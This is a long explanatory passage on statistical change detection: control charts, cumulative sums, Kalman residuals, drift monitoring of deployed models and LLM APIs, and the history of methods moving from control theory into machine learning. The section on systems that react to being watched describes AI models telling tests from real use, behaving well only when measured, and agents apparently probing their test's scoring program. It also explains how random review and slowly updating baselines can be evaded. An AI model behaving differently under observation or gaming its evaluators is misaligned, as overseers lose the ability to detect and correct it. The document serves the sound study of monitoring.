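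n·(average of the last n readings)² / 2.

In the example, the last five readings average 1.2, which gives 5 × 1.44 / 2 = 3.6. This is slightly more than the 3.5 that the cumulative sum reached with an assumed size of 1. The method also detects falls in the average, because squaring removes the sign.

Searching over many sizes makes false alarms more likely, so the threshold has to be higher to keep the same false alarm rate. The formula also has no simple recursion, and the number of possible starting points grows with every reading. In practice, engineers check only starting points within a recent window.

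### Finding faults from prediction errors

In a control system, the measurements keep changing even when nothing is wrong, because the controller acts on the plant. Engineers therefore apply change detection to *residuals*, the differences between the measurements and a filter's predictions. If the model is right and nothing has failed, the residuals of a Kalman filter are independent and average zero.

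Alan Willsky of MIT surveyed methods of this kind in 1976. His *Detection of Abrupt Changes in Dynamic Systems* (1984) explains how to apply the generalized likelihood ratio to residuals. In a linear system, each type of fault adds a fixed pattern to the residuals, scaled by the size of the fault. An engineer can compute these patterns in advance and then check how well the residuals match each one.

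Suppose a tank's temperature wanders at random, and the filter moves its estimate halfway to each new reading. If the thermometer suddenly reads 4 degrees too high, the next residuals rise by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 degrees, because the filter's estimate follows the false readings. The pattern for a fault of size 1 is f = (1, 0.5, 0.25, …). With residuals r and noise variance V, the engineer computes

d = Σ f·r / V, a = Σ f² / V.

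The estimated size of the fault is d/a, and the score to compare with a threshold is d²/a. The quantity a measures how much information the residuals contain about the fault. If V is 1, a never exceeds 1.33 however long the engineer waits. The average score is then about 22 for a fault of 4 degrees, 2.3 for a fault of 1 degree, and 1 for no fault. The 1-degree fault is therefore hard to detect, and more readings won't help.

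A real jump of 4 degrees in the tank would produce the same residuals as the faulty thermometer. No calculation can distinguish the two with only one sensor, but adding a second thermometer would make it possible. Willsky recommends comparing the patterns of different faults during design to find out whether a system needs more sensors.

Another approach runs one Kalman filter for each possible condition of the system and uses Bayes' rule to decide which filter predicts best. It can handle both faults that change how the system behaves and faults that add something to the measurements. But each kind of fault needs a separate filter for every time it could begin. With one normal condition, four kinds of fault and 1,000 time steps, the method needs 4,001 filters.

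The generalized likelihood ratio needs only one filter, and engineers can add it to a system that already has one. Willsky, who helped develop a detector for constant sensor errors on the F-8 aircraft, reports that it also did very well at finding sensors whose readings were off by a constant factor.

Early detection matters most when small errors accumulate. Basseville and Nikiforov give the example of aircraft navigation, where small sensor faults can add up to serious errors in the estimated position. A speed reading that is wrong by 0.1 m/s puts the position off by 360 metres after an hour.

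### A learning rule with the form of a control chart

In 1959 S. W. Roberts proposed the *geometric moving average chart*, which gives recent readings more weight. It follows

g = (1 − α)·g + α·x,

with an alarm when g passes a limit. With α = 0.1, the newest reading has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, and the one before that 8.1%.

The *least-mean-squares* rule, which Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff published in 1960, is the stochastic gradient descent update for a linear model with a squared loss. It changes each weight by the product of the step size, the prediction error and the input. Marano and Sayed (2020), in *Decision-Making Algorithms for Learning and Adaptation with Application to COVID-19 Data*, point out that if the input is always 1, the rule becomes w = (1 − μ)·w + μ·d, where w is the weight, d is the target and μ is the step size. This is Roberts's formula in different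 notation.

The step size therefore involves the same trade-off as the chart's weight. If the average moves from 0 to 1 in the bottle example, a step size of 0.1 brings w to 0.65 after ten bottles, but random variation of about 0.23 remains. A step size of 0.01 reduces the variation to 0.07, but w reaches only 0.10 after ten bottles.

A control engineer compares g with a limit and investigates when g exceeds it, while a learning system adopts w as its new estimate and so adapts to a change without reporting it. The H-infinity guarantee for gradient descent bounds the estimation errors but not the delay before an alarm.

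Marano and Sayed argue that a rule designed for estimation needn't be good at making decisions. They propose adding up log-likelihood ratios instead, as Page did, but keeping the sum between a lower and an upper barrier so that it can return quickly when conditions go back to normal. By their measures of error and delay, this beats least mean squares. The comparison assumes that the designer knows both distributions, which favours a method based on their ratio.

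### Dependence, wrong baselines and slow drift

The guarantees for the cumulative sum can fail badly when readings depend on one another. Suppose a faulty connection sends every reading twice. Every increase and decrease in S then doubles, so a threshold of 6.9 has the same effect as one of 3.45. The average time before a false alarm falls from about 6,400 readings to about 380, well below the guaranteed 1,000.

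The cumulative sum can handle dependent readings if each log-likelihood ratio is computed given all the earlier readings. An exact copy of an earlier reading then adds nothing to the sum. Tze Leung Lai proved that this version is optimal in the limit of rare false alarms, under general conditions on the dependence. It requires a model of how each reading depends on the previous ones. In linear control systems, the Kalman filter supplies that model, but errors in the model can make the filter's residuals dependent.

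A wrong baseline can do as much damage. An engineer who estimates the normal average from 25 bottles will typically be off by 0.2 ml. If the estimate is 0.2 ml too low, false alarms come every 670 bottles or so instead of every 6,400. If it is 0.2 ml too high, detecting a rise of 1 ml takes 21 bottles instead of 14. With 2,500 bottles the typical error shrinks to 0.02 ml, and an estimate that is too low by that amount still leaves about 5,000 bottles between false alarms.

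An engineer can also put the baseline in an uncertainty set. If the normal average may be anywhere up to 0.2 ml and the change brings it to at least 1 ml, the hardest case to distinguish is 0.2 against 1. Designing for that case gives

S = max(0, S + 0.8·(x − 0.6)).

With a threshold of ln 1000, this guarantees at least 1,000 bottles before a false alarm for every baseline in the set, but detecting a change to 1 ml takes about 21 bottles instead of 14.

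Slow drift doesn't fit the theory, because it has no single moment of change. Basseville and Nikiforov define an abrupt change as one that is instantaneous or very fast compared with the time between measurements. If the average error rises by 0.001 ml per bottle, S tends to rise only after 500 bottles, although random variation may cause an alarm earlier.

Engineers often update the baseline to allow for harmless changes, such as the seasons, but this can also hide a harmful drift. If the fill volume rises by 0.001 ml per bottle and the baseline is a moving average that gives each new reading a weight of 0.01, the baseline stays only 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 ml below the readings on average. The gap is still 0.1 ml after 10,000 bottles, when the machine overfills by 10 ml. An attacker who can change the process slowly enough can exploit the same weakness.

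## Monitoring deployed models for change

An engineer can measure every bottle that leaves a filling machine. The operator of a machine-learning model sees each input and the model's answer immediately, but may not learn the correct answer until weeks later, if ever. Some changes are impossible to detect without the correct answers.

### Input shift and concept drift

A *distribution shift* is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Let X be an input and Y its correct answer. In an *input shift*, only P(X) changes, so the model receives a different mix of inputs. In *concept drift*, P(Y | X) changes, so the same input has a different correct answer, or the same possible answers with different probabilities.

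Suppose a filter marks an email as spam if it mentions an invoice. Among all other emails, 10% are spam throughout.

| | Emails that mention an invoice | Spam among them | Filter's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At training | 20% | 90% | 10% |
| After an input shift | 60% | 90% | 10% |
| After concept drift | 20% | 10% | 26% |

If the texts look the same after the concept drift as before, the filter still marks 20% of emails as spam. The error rate has more than doubled, but no test that uses only the emails and the filter's outputs can detect the change, however much data it covers. The input shift is easy to detect from the same data but does no harm.

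Real shifts often combine more than one kind of change. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic changes how common a disease is and mutations can change its symptoms.

### Detectors that use the model's errors

In 2004 João Gama and colleagues proposed monitoring the error rate directly. Their detector computes the error rate p since monitoring began and its standard error s = √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of examples. It also stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest, and raises an alarm when

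p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min.

If the concept drift begins after 1,000 emails, the alarm comes about 135 emails later. If it begins after 10,000, the alarm takes about 390 emails, because the long record of good performance dilutes the new errors. The rule also has no proven limit on false alarms.

Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà's ADWIN (2007) discards old data instead. It keeps a window of recent results and tries every way of splitting it into an older part of length n₀ and a newer part of length n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than

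√( (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4(n₀ + n₁)/δ) / 2 ),

it reports a change and drops the older part. With δ = 1%, it detects the concept drift after about 350 emails if the drift begins at email 1,000, and after about 310 if it begins at email 10,000. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ at each step, but over many steps false alarms can still add up.

### Detectors for unlabelled data

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of testing whether recent inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Images contain too many numbers to compare directly, so each method first reduced each image to a shorter list of numbers. Using an already trained classifier for this step worked best. The tests work without correct answers, so they can detect input shifts but not pure concept drift.

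Such a test limits false alarms only for a single planned comparison. An operator who runs one on fresh data every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

*Conformal test martingales* allow continuous checking. The operator scores how strange each new example is and ranks it among the earlier ones. If the order of the examples carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The operator places imaginary bets that the ranks are not equally likely. Suppose the stake grows by 50% when an example ranks in the stranger half and shrinks by 50% otherwise. Without a change, the bets are fair, so the probability that an initial stake of 1 ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If 80% of examples rank in the stranger half after a change, the stake reaches 100 after about 25 examples.

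*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) points out that this method, unlike the cumulative sum, doesn't need exact distributions. It can also detect concept drift if the strangeness score uses the correct answers. In a test by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the stakes began to rise soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰.

However, the method detects a change more slowly the longer it has run without one, because the stake tends to shrink in the meantime. After 100 unchanged examples, the stake has typically shrunk to about a millionth, and detecting the change then takes about 100 examples instead of 25.

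### E-detectors

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this problem by starting a new bet at every observation and adding up all the stakes. For the spam filter, let x be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. The sum R starts at zero and follows

R = (1 + R) · (1 + 2(x − 0.1)).

An error multiplies the stakes by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies them by 0.8, so the average multiplier is at most 1 if the chance of an error is at most 10%. By the same argument as for the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, an alarm at R = 1,000 gives an average of at least 1,000 emails before a false alarm. Once the concept drift occurs, the alarm takes about 67 emails, to first order, whether the filter has already run for 1,000 emails or 10,000.

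The emails don't have to be independent or follow any particular distribution. But the chance of an error must stay at or below 10% given everything that came before, so duplicated emails would break the guarantee. The short delay depends on knowing the normal error rate, which ADWIN doesn't need, and on choosing a suitable multiplier. An operator who doesn't know the size of the change can average several e-detectors with different multipliers without losing the guarantee.

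Shin and colleagues applied the method to the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team's point margins, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80 points. Set to average at least 1,000 games before a false alarm, the method detected the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned.

Engineers can also use such bets to check an uncertainty set. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, whichever process in the set is the true one. An alarm is therefore evidence that the real system lies outside the set, in which case a worst-case guarantee based on the set may no longer apply.

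### Alarms only for harmful shifts

Most of these detectors can raise an alarm about a change that does no damage. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead test whether the model's *risk*, its average loss, has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. The operator computes an upper limit on the risk from labelled test data, and a lower limit on the risk in use that remains valid however often the operator checks it. An alarm follows when

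lower limit in use > upper limit at training + tolerance.

If the spam filter's error rate at training was at most 12.5% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the lower limit on its current error rate must exceed 17.5% to trigger an alarm. The input shift leaves the true rate at 10%, so it will probably never trigger one. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen δ, even if monitoring never stops.

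In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred handwritten digits, shifted them sideways or drew zigzags over them. Only the sideways shift consistently raised a classifier's error rate by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points. To a person, it is arguably the mildest of the three changes, so an operator judging by eye could have ignored it.

When conditions keep changing, the test uses the average risk since monitoring began, which can hide a late increase in risk. If the concept drift starts after 10,000 emails, the average error rate passes 17.5% only after almost 9,000 more. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this, but the guarantee is then weaker: a false alarm takes at least 1/δ observations on average.

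All of these tests need some correct answers, though the answers may arrive late. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes how to use fewer correct answers by combining a small number of them with predicted ones.

### Unannounced changes in language-model services

Many companies use language models through an *API*, a connection over which they send prompts and receive answers. The provider can replace or alter the model without telling them.

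In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single token at a time and compare the average probabilities that the model assigns to possible tokens. Their method can detect a single step of further training at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, but only some services provide these probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's output. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are tied for the highest score, then sends those prompts at a temperature near zero, where the model almost always picks the token with the higher score. If a tiny change to the model raises one token's score by 0.01, that token's share of the answers rises from 50% to 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001.

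This method can check a model hourly for about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. It scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the best competing method with the same access and cost. Chauvin and colleagues also checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public change log, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one.

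The paper doesn't report an average time between false alarms or a detection delay. With hourly checks, a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about 88 false alarms a year. The rule used to identify the eight changes required at least four days of stable results before and after each one, so a live alarm under that rule would have been at least four days late.

A provider might also send only some requests to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unlikely from the advertised model. Because honest providers also use different settings, the method sets its alarm threshold using a range of legitimate configurations, which is an uncertainty set for the unchanged service. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) instead applies the cumulative sum to each provider's accuracy on labelled tasks, which ignores changes that don't affect the answers.

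### Monitoring safety-relevant behaviour

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a model on the same prompts. A scoring program rates the toxicity of each answer, and a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet on the differences between the versions. The test raises an alarm when the stake reaches twenty times its starting value, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%. Developers can set a tolerance for small differences so that a harmless update does not cause an alarm.

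The scoring program may be a language model that changes without notice. If the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the grader has changed. A tank with one thermometer presents the same problem, because a changed reading could come from the tank or the thermometer. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) adds a set of 200 answers with fixed human scores, and the current grader re-scores one of them after every five new items. Since changes in the product cannot affect these answers, a shift in the grader's scores for them must come from the grader.

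Li compared three detectors on this stream of re-scored answers. An ordinary test, repeated after every observation, raised false alarms in 75% of streams in which nothing changed. A version of Page's cumulative sum had a false-alarm rate of 8%, but it detected a switch to a slightly more generous grader in only 8% of streams, which is no better than chance. The betting method had a false-alarm rate of 3% and detected the switch in 97% of streams. On a second data set, the cumulative sum improved to 40% detection, compared with 83% for the betting method. These results come from Li's tests of his own method.

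Other monitors work within a single answer or conversation. The monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) raises an alarm when a second model's safety score falls below a fixed limit, much like Shewhart's chart. This rule was competitive with more complex sequential tests, and the choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, monitoring a dedicated checking model's score caught more than 90% of wrong mathematical solutions, while monitoring the generating model's own confidence caught about half.

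*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses a learned cumulative sum to find where a text begins to contain made-up claims. Its delay of 12 tokens is short, but that figure covers only the cases the method detected. The setting also allows one false alarm per 100 correct tokens, so an accurate 500-token answer would trigger about five false alarms.

| Change to detect | False alarms | Detected | Delay |
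|---|---|---|---|
| More toxic version of a model | below 5% | almost 80% for the subtlest change | up to 2,000 answers |
| Slightly more generous grader | 3% of streams | 97% | median 498 items |
| Large artificial change in the grader | 3% of streams | 97% | median 120 items |
| Wrong mathematical solution | about 30% | over 90% | about half the solution |
| Start of made-up claims | 1 per 100 tokens | | 12 tokens |

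*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, with false alarms limited to 5%, the best detector found only 6.7% of the changes in one set of conversations. The model's performance had started to decline at the first turn, so there was no normal period to use as a baseline. In another test, which removed this early decline, rules developed on GPT-4o-mini did not carry over to other models. A cumulative sum detected 6 of 18 changes on one model and 1 of 18 on the other.

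### When an evaluator can stop

Evaluators can also use sequential statistics to decide when they have tested a model enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance. If evaluators check it after every answer and stop when they like the result, the interval will miss the true value more than 5% of the time. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, all contain the true value.

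*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing when a Bayesian interval becomes narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. In nine evaluations with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool removed 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by at most 2.2 percentage points. The intervals depend on a statistical model of the results, so they don't have the same guarantee as a confidence sequence.

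Stopping early is risky when a rare success would reveal a dangerous capability. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of failing 100 attempts in a row, and a 5% chance of failing 300. The tool therefore treats its interval as five times wider when the measured success rate is below 1%. None of the nine main evaluations had such a low rate, so Pilditch tested this safeguard separately.

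### From safety agendas to laboratory practice

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in 2016, listed robustness to distribution shift among its five research problems, giving the example of a cleaning robot whose habits learned on a factory floor could be dangerous in an office. The paper named change detection among the relevant fields and cited a survey by Basseville. In 2021, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety", by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, made monitoring one of its four main themes, but focused more on unusual inputs and hidden functions in a model than on changes over time.

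Laboratories publish extensive tests of new models before release, but much less about how they check for changes afterwards. Chauvin and colleagues describe one failure, in which software faults at Anthropic in 2025 made Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, even though they affected 16% of requests to one model at their peak. In its own account, Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its users.

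Faults that affect only some requests are hard to find by measuring average quality. Suppose a model normally fails 10% of test tasks, and a fault raises the failure rate to 26% for 16% of requests. The overall rate rises to only 12.6%. With a threshold of ln 1000, a cumulative sum designed for exactly this change would need about 2,000 graded tasks to detect it, compared with 67 if the fault affected every request. A laboratory could easily run 2,000 tasks, but an evaluation of a few hundred would probably miss the fault.

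### Systems that react to being watched

Unlike a worn valve on a bottling line, an AI system may behave differently when it is being observed. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading language models could tell tests from real use much better than chance.

Shin and colleagues show that their limit on false alarms in change detection holds even if an adversary chooses when the change happens and what data follow. Their limits on detection delay, however, assume that the data after the change don't depend on what came before. If a system behaves normally whenever someone measures it, the measurements contain no change to detect, so the monitor may never raise an alarm even though it still meets its false-alarm guarantee.

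Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a test that ends when a system is approved cannot limit what happens afterwards, but continued monitoring can if an alarm permanently revokes the approval. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that a monitor whose baseline keeps updating can detect a lasting change only until the baseline absorbs it.

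Operators can make it harder for a system to behave well only when watched by reviewing a random share of its actions without announcing which. If they review 5%, the probability that 50 harmful actions all go unreviewed is about 8%. But a single harmful action has a 95% chance of going unreviewed, so random review cannot be relied on to prevent a disaster that takes only one action. Random review also works only if the system can't tell which actions people will review, and the agents in the July 2026 incident were apparently trying to learn how their test's scoring program worked.

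## How the methods crossed between fields, and how long it took

E. S. Page published the cumulative sum method in 1954, and researchers were applying it to commercial language-model services in 2026. For most of those 72 years there were no such services to monitor, so the lag alone does not show that machine-learning researchers overlooked a useful tool or that a boundary between fields caused the delay.

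### Six methods and their dates

In this table, *adoption* means researchers knowingly took a method from an older field, *rediscovery* means they worked it out again, and *neglect* means most of them did not use it. Any of the methods may have less well-known early uses.

| Method | First statement | Early use in machine learning | Wide use | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1960–61, optimal control | 1982, neural networks | From 1986 | Rediscovery |
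| H-infinity analysis of learning rules | 1981, control | 1993, gradient descent | None | Adoption, then neglect |
| Min-max training | 1940s, statistics; 1981, control | 2000, reinforcement learning | From about 2017 | Part adoption, part rediscovery |
| Quadratic constraints | 1940s, control; general form in 1997 | 2001, neural controllers; 2019, image classifiers | Specialists only | Adoption |
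| Influence functions | 1974, statistics | 2004, support vector machines | From 2017 | Adoption |
| Cumulative sums | 1954, quality control | 2000s, data streams | In data-stream software, rarely for language models | Adoption in one branch, neglect elsewhere |

H-infinity theory reached machine learning quickly but had little effect on practice. Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath presented their result on gradient descent at the main neural-network conference in 1993, twelve years after Zames proposed the H-infinity criterion. The result explained why an existing algorithm worked, so people training networks had no reason to change their methods.

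Min-max training in machine learning had two origins. Morimoto and Doya borrowed H-infinity control's game between a controller and a disturbance. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started from the discovery that small changes to an image could fool a classifier. In 2017 Aleksander Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem and traced such problems back to Abraham Wald.

Influence functions had one of the longest lags, even though statisticians and machine-learning researchers often share journals and university departments. Andreas Christmann and Ingo Steinwart had applied influence functions to support vector machines by 2004, but the method became widely used in machine learning only with Koh and Liang's paper in 2017, 43 years after Hampel's.

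### Backpropagation from flight paths to neural networks

In 1960 Henry Kelley, an engineer at Grumman Aircraft, published a method for finding the best flight path for an aircraft. It starts with any path, computes how the outcome depends on each command, and improves the commands in small steps. Arthur Bryson, then at Harvard, developed a similar method for processes with many stages. Stuart Dreyfus, a programmer at the RAND Corporation who later became Bryson's doctoral student, found a simpler derivation that uses only the chain rule of calculus.

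| Who | Purpose | Earliest version | Main publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelley | Flight paths | 1960 | 1960 |
| Bryson | Multi-stage control | 1961 | 1962 |
| Dreyfus | Simpler derivation | 1961 | 1962 |
| Linnainmaa | Rounding errors | 1970, in Finnish | 1976 |
| Werbos | A model of intelligence, then forecasting | about 1971 | 1974 thesis; 1982 for neural networks |
| Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams | Neural networks | 1982 | 1986 |

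Sources disagree about several of these dates, usually because they cite different versions of the same work. *Who invented backpropagation?* (Schmidhuber, 2014) dates Bryson's method to 1961, when Bryson presented it at a Harvard symposium. *Reticulating Splines* gives 1962, the year of a journal article by Bryson and Walter Denham. The Chessprogramming wiki lists Dreyfus's 1961 RAND paper, while other sources cite the 1962 journal version. *backstory of backpropagation*, an essay based largely on interviews with the participants, says the adjoint method was widely known among control theorists in the 1950s. That is plausible for the costate equations, which Lev Pontryagin's group developed in that decade, but the gradient methods of Kelley and Bryson came a few years later.

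These methods already covered neural networks. In *Artificial neural networks, back propagation, and the Kelley-Bryson gradient procedure*, Dreyfus (1990) pointed out that stacking all the training examples into one large network turns training into a standard control problem. With 100 examples and ten neurons per layer, the state is a list of 1,000 numbers, and each weight acts on every example at once. Dreyfus wrote that neural-network researchers had "rediscovered" the Kelley–Bryson formulas.

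*Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) lists other independent versions of the method from chemical engineering, circuit design and compiler research. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, devised his in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors accumulate in a long calculation. His version handles any sequence of differentiable operations, not only a chain of layers. But he didn't promote it as a fast way to compute gradients, and his thesis was in Finnish, so it attracted little attention until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank had himself reinvented the method in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient takes much more computation than the function itself.

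Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, came to the idea of backpropagation around 1971 while trying to turn Freud's theory of psychic energy into mathematics. His committee included Yu-Chi Ho, a former student of Bryson's and co-author with him of a 1969 textbook that Schmidhuber lists among the precursors of backpropagation. According to Werbos, Ho doubted that the method would work for neural networks, and the committee told him to prove some theorems first. When he came back with a simpler version, the committee called it too trivial for a Harvard doctorate. He used the method in his 1974 thesis to fit a statistical model of nationalism and political change. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* dates Werbos's first published application to neural networks to 1982.

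David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, worked the method out again in 1982 while trying to extend the Widrow–Hoff rule from a single layer to several. He wrote it up in 1985 with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, and *Nature* published the paper in 1986. *Automatic Differentiation* (2015), a survey, mainly credits this work with making backpropagation popular. Rumelhart later said that perhaps his group should have searched harder for earlier work, but that they hadn't known there was any.

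Much of this history rests on interviews from the 1990s, and Werbos is the only source for what happened with his committee. A separate interview from 1991 supports one part of his story. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research whom Werbos had asked for support, said that he remembered Werbos and had considered the method impractical.

### Robust control in economics

Economists took robust control directly from engineers. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent published a paper on a related problem in a control-engineering journal in 1995. They brought the approach to a wider audience of economists with "Robust Control and Model Uncertainty" in 2001 and published the book *Robustness* in 2008.

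In their version, a decision-maker, such as a central bank, has a nominal model of the economy and suspects that it is slightly wrong. An imagined opponent replaces the model's probabilities with worse ones. The opponent pays a penalty of θ for each unit of Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new probabilities and the nominal ones. If U is the payoff, the worst case, including the penalty, is worth

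−θ · ln E[e^(−U/θ)],

where E is the average under the nominal model. The penalty θ has the same role as γ² in the H-infinity game.

Suppose a policy pays 10 or 0 with equal probability, so its nominal value is 5. If θ is 100, the opponent raises the probability of the bad outcome to 52.5%, and the policy is worth 4.9. If θ is 10, the opponent raises the probability to 73%, and the policy is worth 3.8.

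Hansen and Sargent also proposed choosing θ so that the opponent's model is hard to distinguish from the nominal one with the data available, since a careful decision-maker would already have noticed a large error. Suppose the nominal model puts average growth at 2% a year, with independent yearly variation of 2 percentage points. With 50 years of data, someone choosing between this model and one with average growth of 1.5% will pick the wrong one 19% of the time. If the alternative is 1%, the error rate falls to 4%. An economist who requires an error rate of at least 10% would therefore let the opponent propose 1.5% but not 1%. Unlike the 8/255 limit for images, this method bases the size of the uncertainty set on evidence.

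Christopher Sims criticized the approach in 2001. He argued that using a min-max rule amounts to acting on a particular pessimistic belief, and that its users should check whether they find this belief reasonable.

Economists had used linear-quadratic regulators and Kalman filters for years, so they already knew much of the mathematics of control engineering. Even so, 14 years passed between Zames's proposal and Hansen and Sargent's first paper on the subject. Some delay therefore seems normal even between fields that share much of their mathematics.

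### Journals, vocabulary and teaching

If separate journals and terminology caused the delays, we would expect researchers to reinvent methods without citing the originals, and methods to spread faster when someone knows both fields. Rumelhart's story fits the first prediction, as do Roberts's control chart of 1959 and the Widrow–Hoff rule of 1960, which introduced the same formula in different notation.

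Terminology may also have kept people from noticing Werbos's thesis, "Beyond Regression". He gave a copy to Laveen Kanal, a pattern recognition specialist, who didn't read it. Kanal later wondered whether he would have paid more attention if the title had mentioned training multilayer neural networks, or whether he had too little interest in neural networks for the title to matter.

Later students often learned a version of the history without control theory. *History of Neural Networks Research*, a University of Washington course slide, credits backpropagation to Werbos in 1974, Parker in 1985, and Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986. Recht, who has worked in both control and machine learning, writes in *At least it's an ethos?* that robust control is difficult and universities seldom teach it. He isn't sure that his own university, Berkeley, ever does. This is his impression, and other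 universities do teach the subject.

The second prediction fails in the case where it seemed most likely to hold. Ho knew Bryson's method as well as almost anyone and had a student who wanted to apply it to neural networks, but according to Werbos, Ho held the student back.

Specialists in numerical computing kept reinventing the method, which the boundary between control and AI also doesn't explain. The fast method was obscure even among people whose main job was computing gradients. Griewank quotes the optimization researcher Philip Wolfe, who complained in 1982 that people commonly thought computing a function of n variables and its gradient took about n + 1 times as much work as computing the function alone. Wolfe put the usual ratio at 1.5. For a function of 1,000 variables, the misconception overstates the work by a factor of almost 700.

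### How often AI researchers cite other fields

Citation counts can show whether AI research in general is isolated from other fields. In *We are Who We Cite*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023) analysed about 77,000 papers on natural language processing and their 3.1 million citations. They used a classifier that was 86% accurate to assign each cited paper to one or more of 23 fields. The share of citations that went to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Over the whole period, 7.6% went to linguistics and 2.8% to mathematics.

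Wahle and colleagues also computed a diversity index,

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₂₃²),

where each p is one field's share of the citations. The index is 0 if all citations go to one field and approaches 1 if they spread evenly over many. It fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022. When 83% of citations go to computer science, the index can't exceed 1 − 0.83², or 0.31, however widely the rest are spread.

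*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares citations within and between AI fields from 2015 to 2024. Researchers in language processing, machine learning and computer vision each cited their own community 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as they would have by choosing papers at random. Citations between communities were below the random level for every pair, although vision papers cited machine learning at close to that level. Random choice is a weak baseline, because a paper on object recognition has good reasons to cite others on the same subject.

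Studies disagree about the trend. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024 and found that AI researchers increasingly drew on outside disciplines. That finding covers all outside disciplines together, so it does not show how often AI researchers read control theory. The samples also differ, because Wahle and colleagues covered only language processing.

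Funding may also affect how methods cross between fields. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers ten leading conferences, reports that papers funded by large technology companies are more insular than others.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together. It used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences, none of which specializes in control, and then mapped co-authorship. It found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one of the two groups. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised the figure to 90.7%, so much of the contact between the groups depended on a small number of people. *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020) found rapid growth in safety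 research after 2015, but neither study measured links to engineering.

How often AI-safety researchers use control engineering therefore remains an open question. Citation counts would answer it only in part, because people also bring ideas from one field to another without citing them. Werbos, for example, had taken a minor in decision and control before his doctorate, and a count of his citations might not show what he learned from it.

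### Standards of proof

According to Recht, AI researchers build things and fix bugs as they appear, whereas control theorists want the mathematics first, because a failure in an aircraft can be catastrophic. If this difference in temperament delayed the movement of methods between the fields, we would expect control theorists to hold back methods that lack proofs, and machine-learning researchers to adopt what works and set the guarantees aside.

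The behavior of Werbos's committee was consistent with the first prediction. Adversarial training and certificates fit the second. Both address the same worst case, but many more developers use adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs, than certificates, which prove that none exist.

Machine-learning researchers had good reasons for not insisting on worst-case guarantees. In *Machine learning in the wild*, an interview with Beyer (2015), Recht described how Feng Niu, a graduate student he worked with, was trying to train one model on several processors at once. The usual method uses locks, which make the processors take turns changing the shared parameters. Niu turned the locks off out of frustration, and training became much faster. In the worst case, the processors would overwrite one another's work and performance would suffer, so a designer who insisted on a worst-case guarantee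 would have kept the locks. In practice, the collisions were random and did little harm, and Recht and his colleagues worked out why afterwards.

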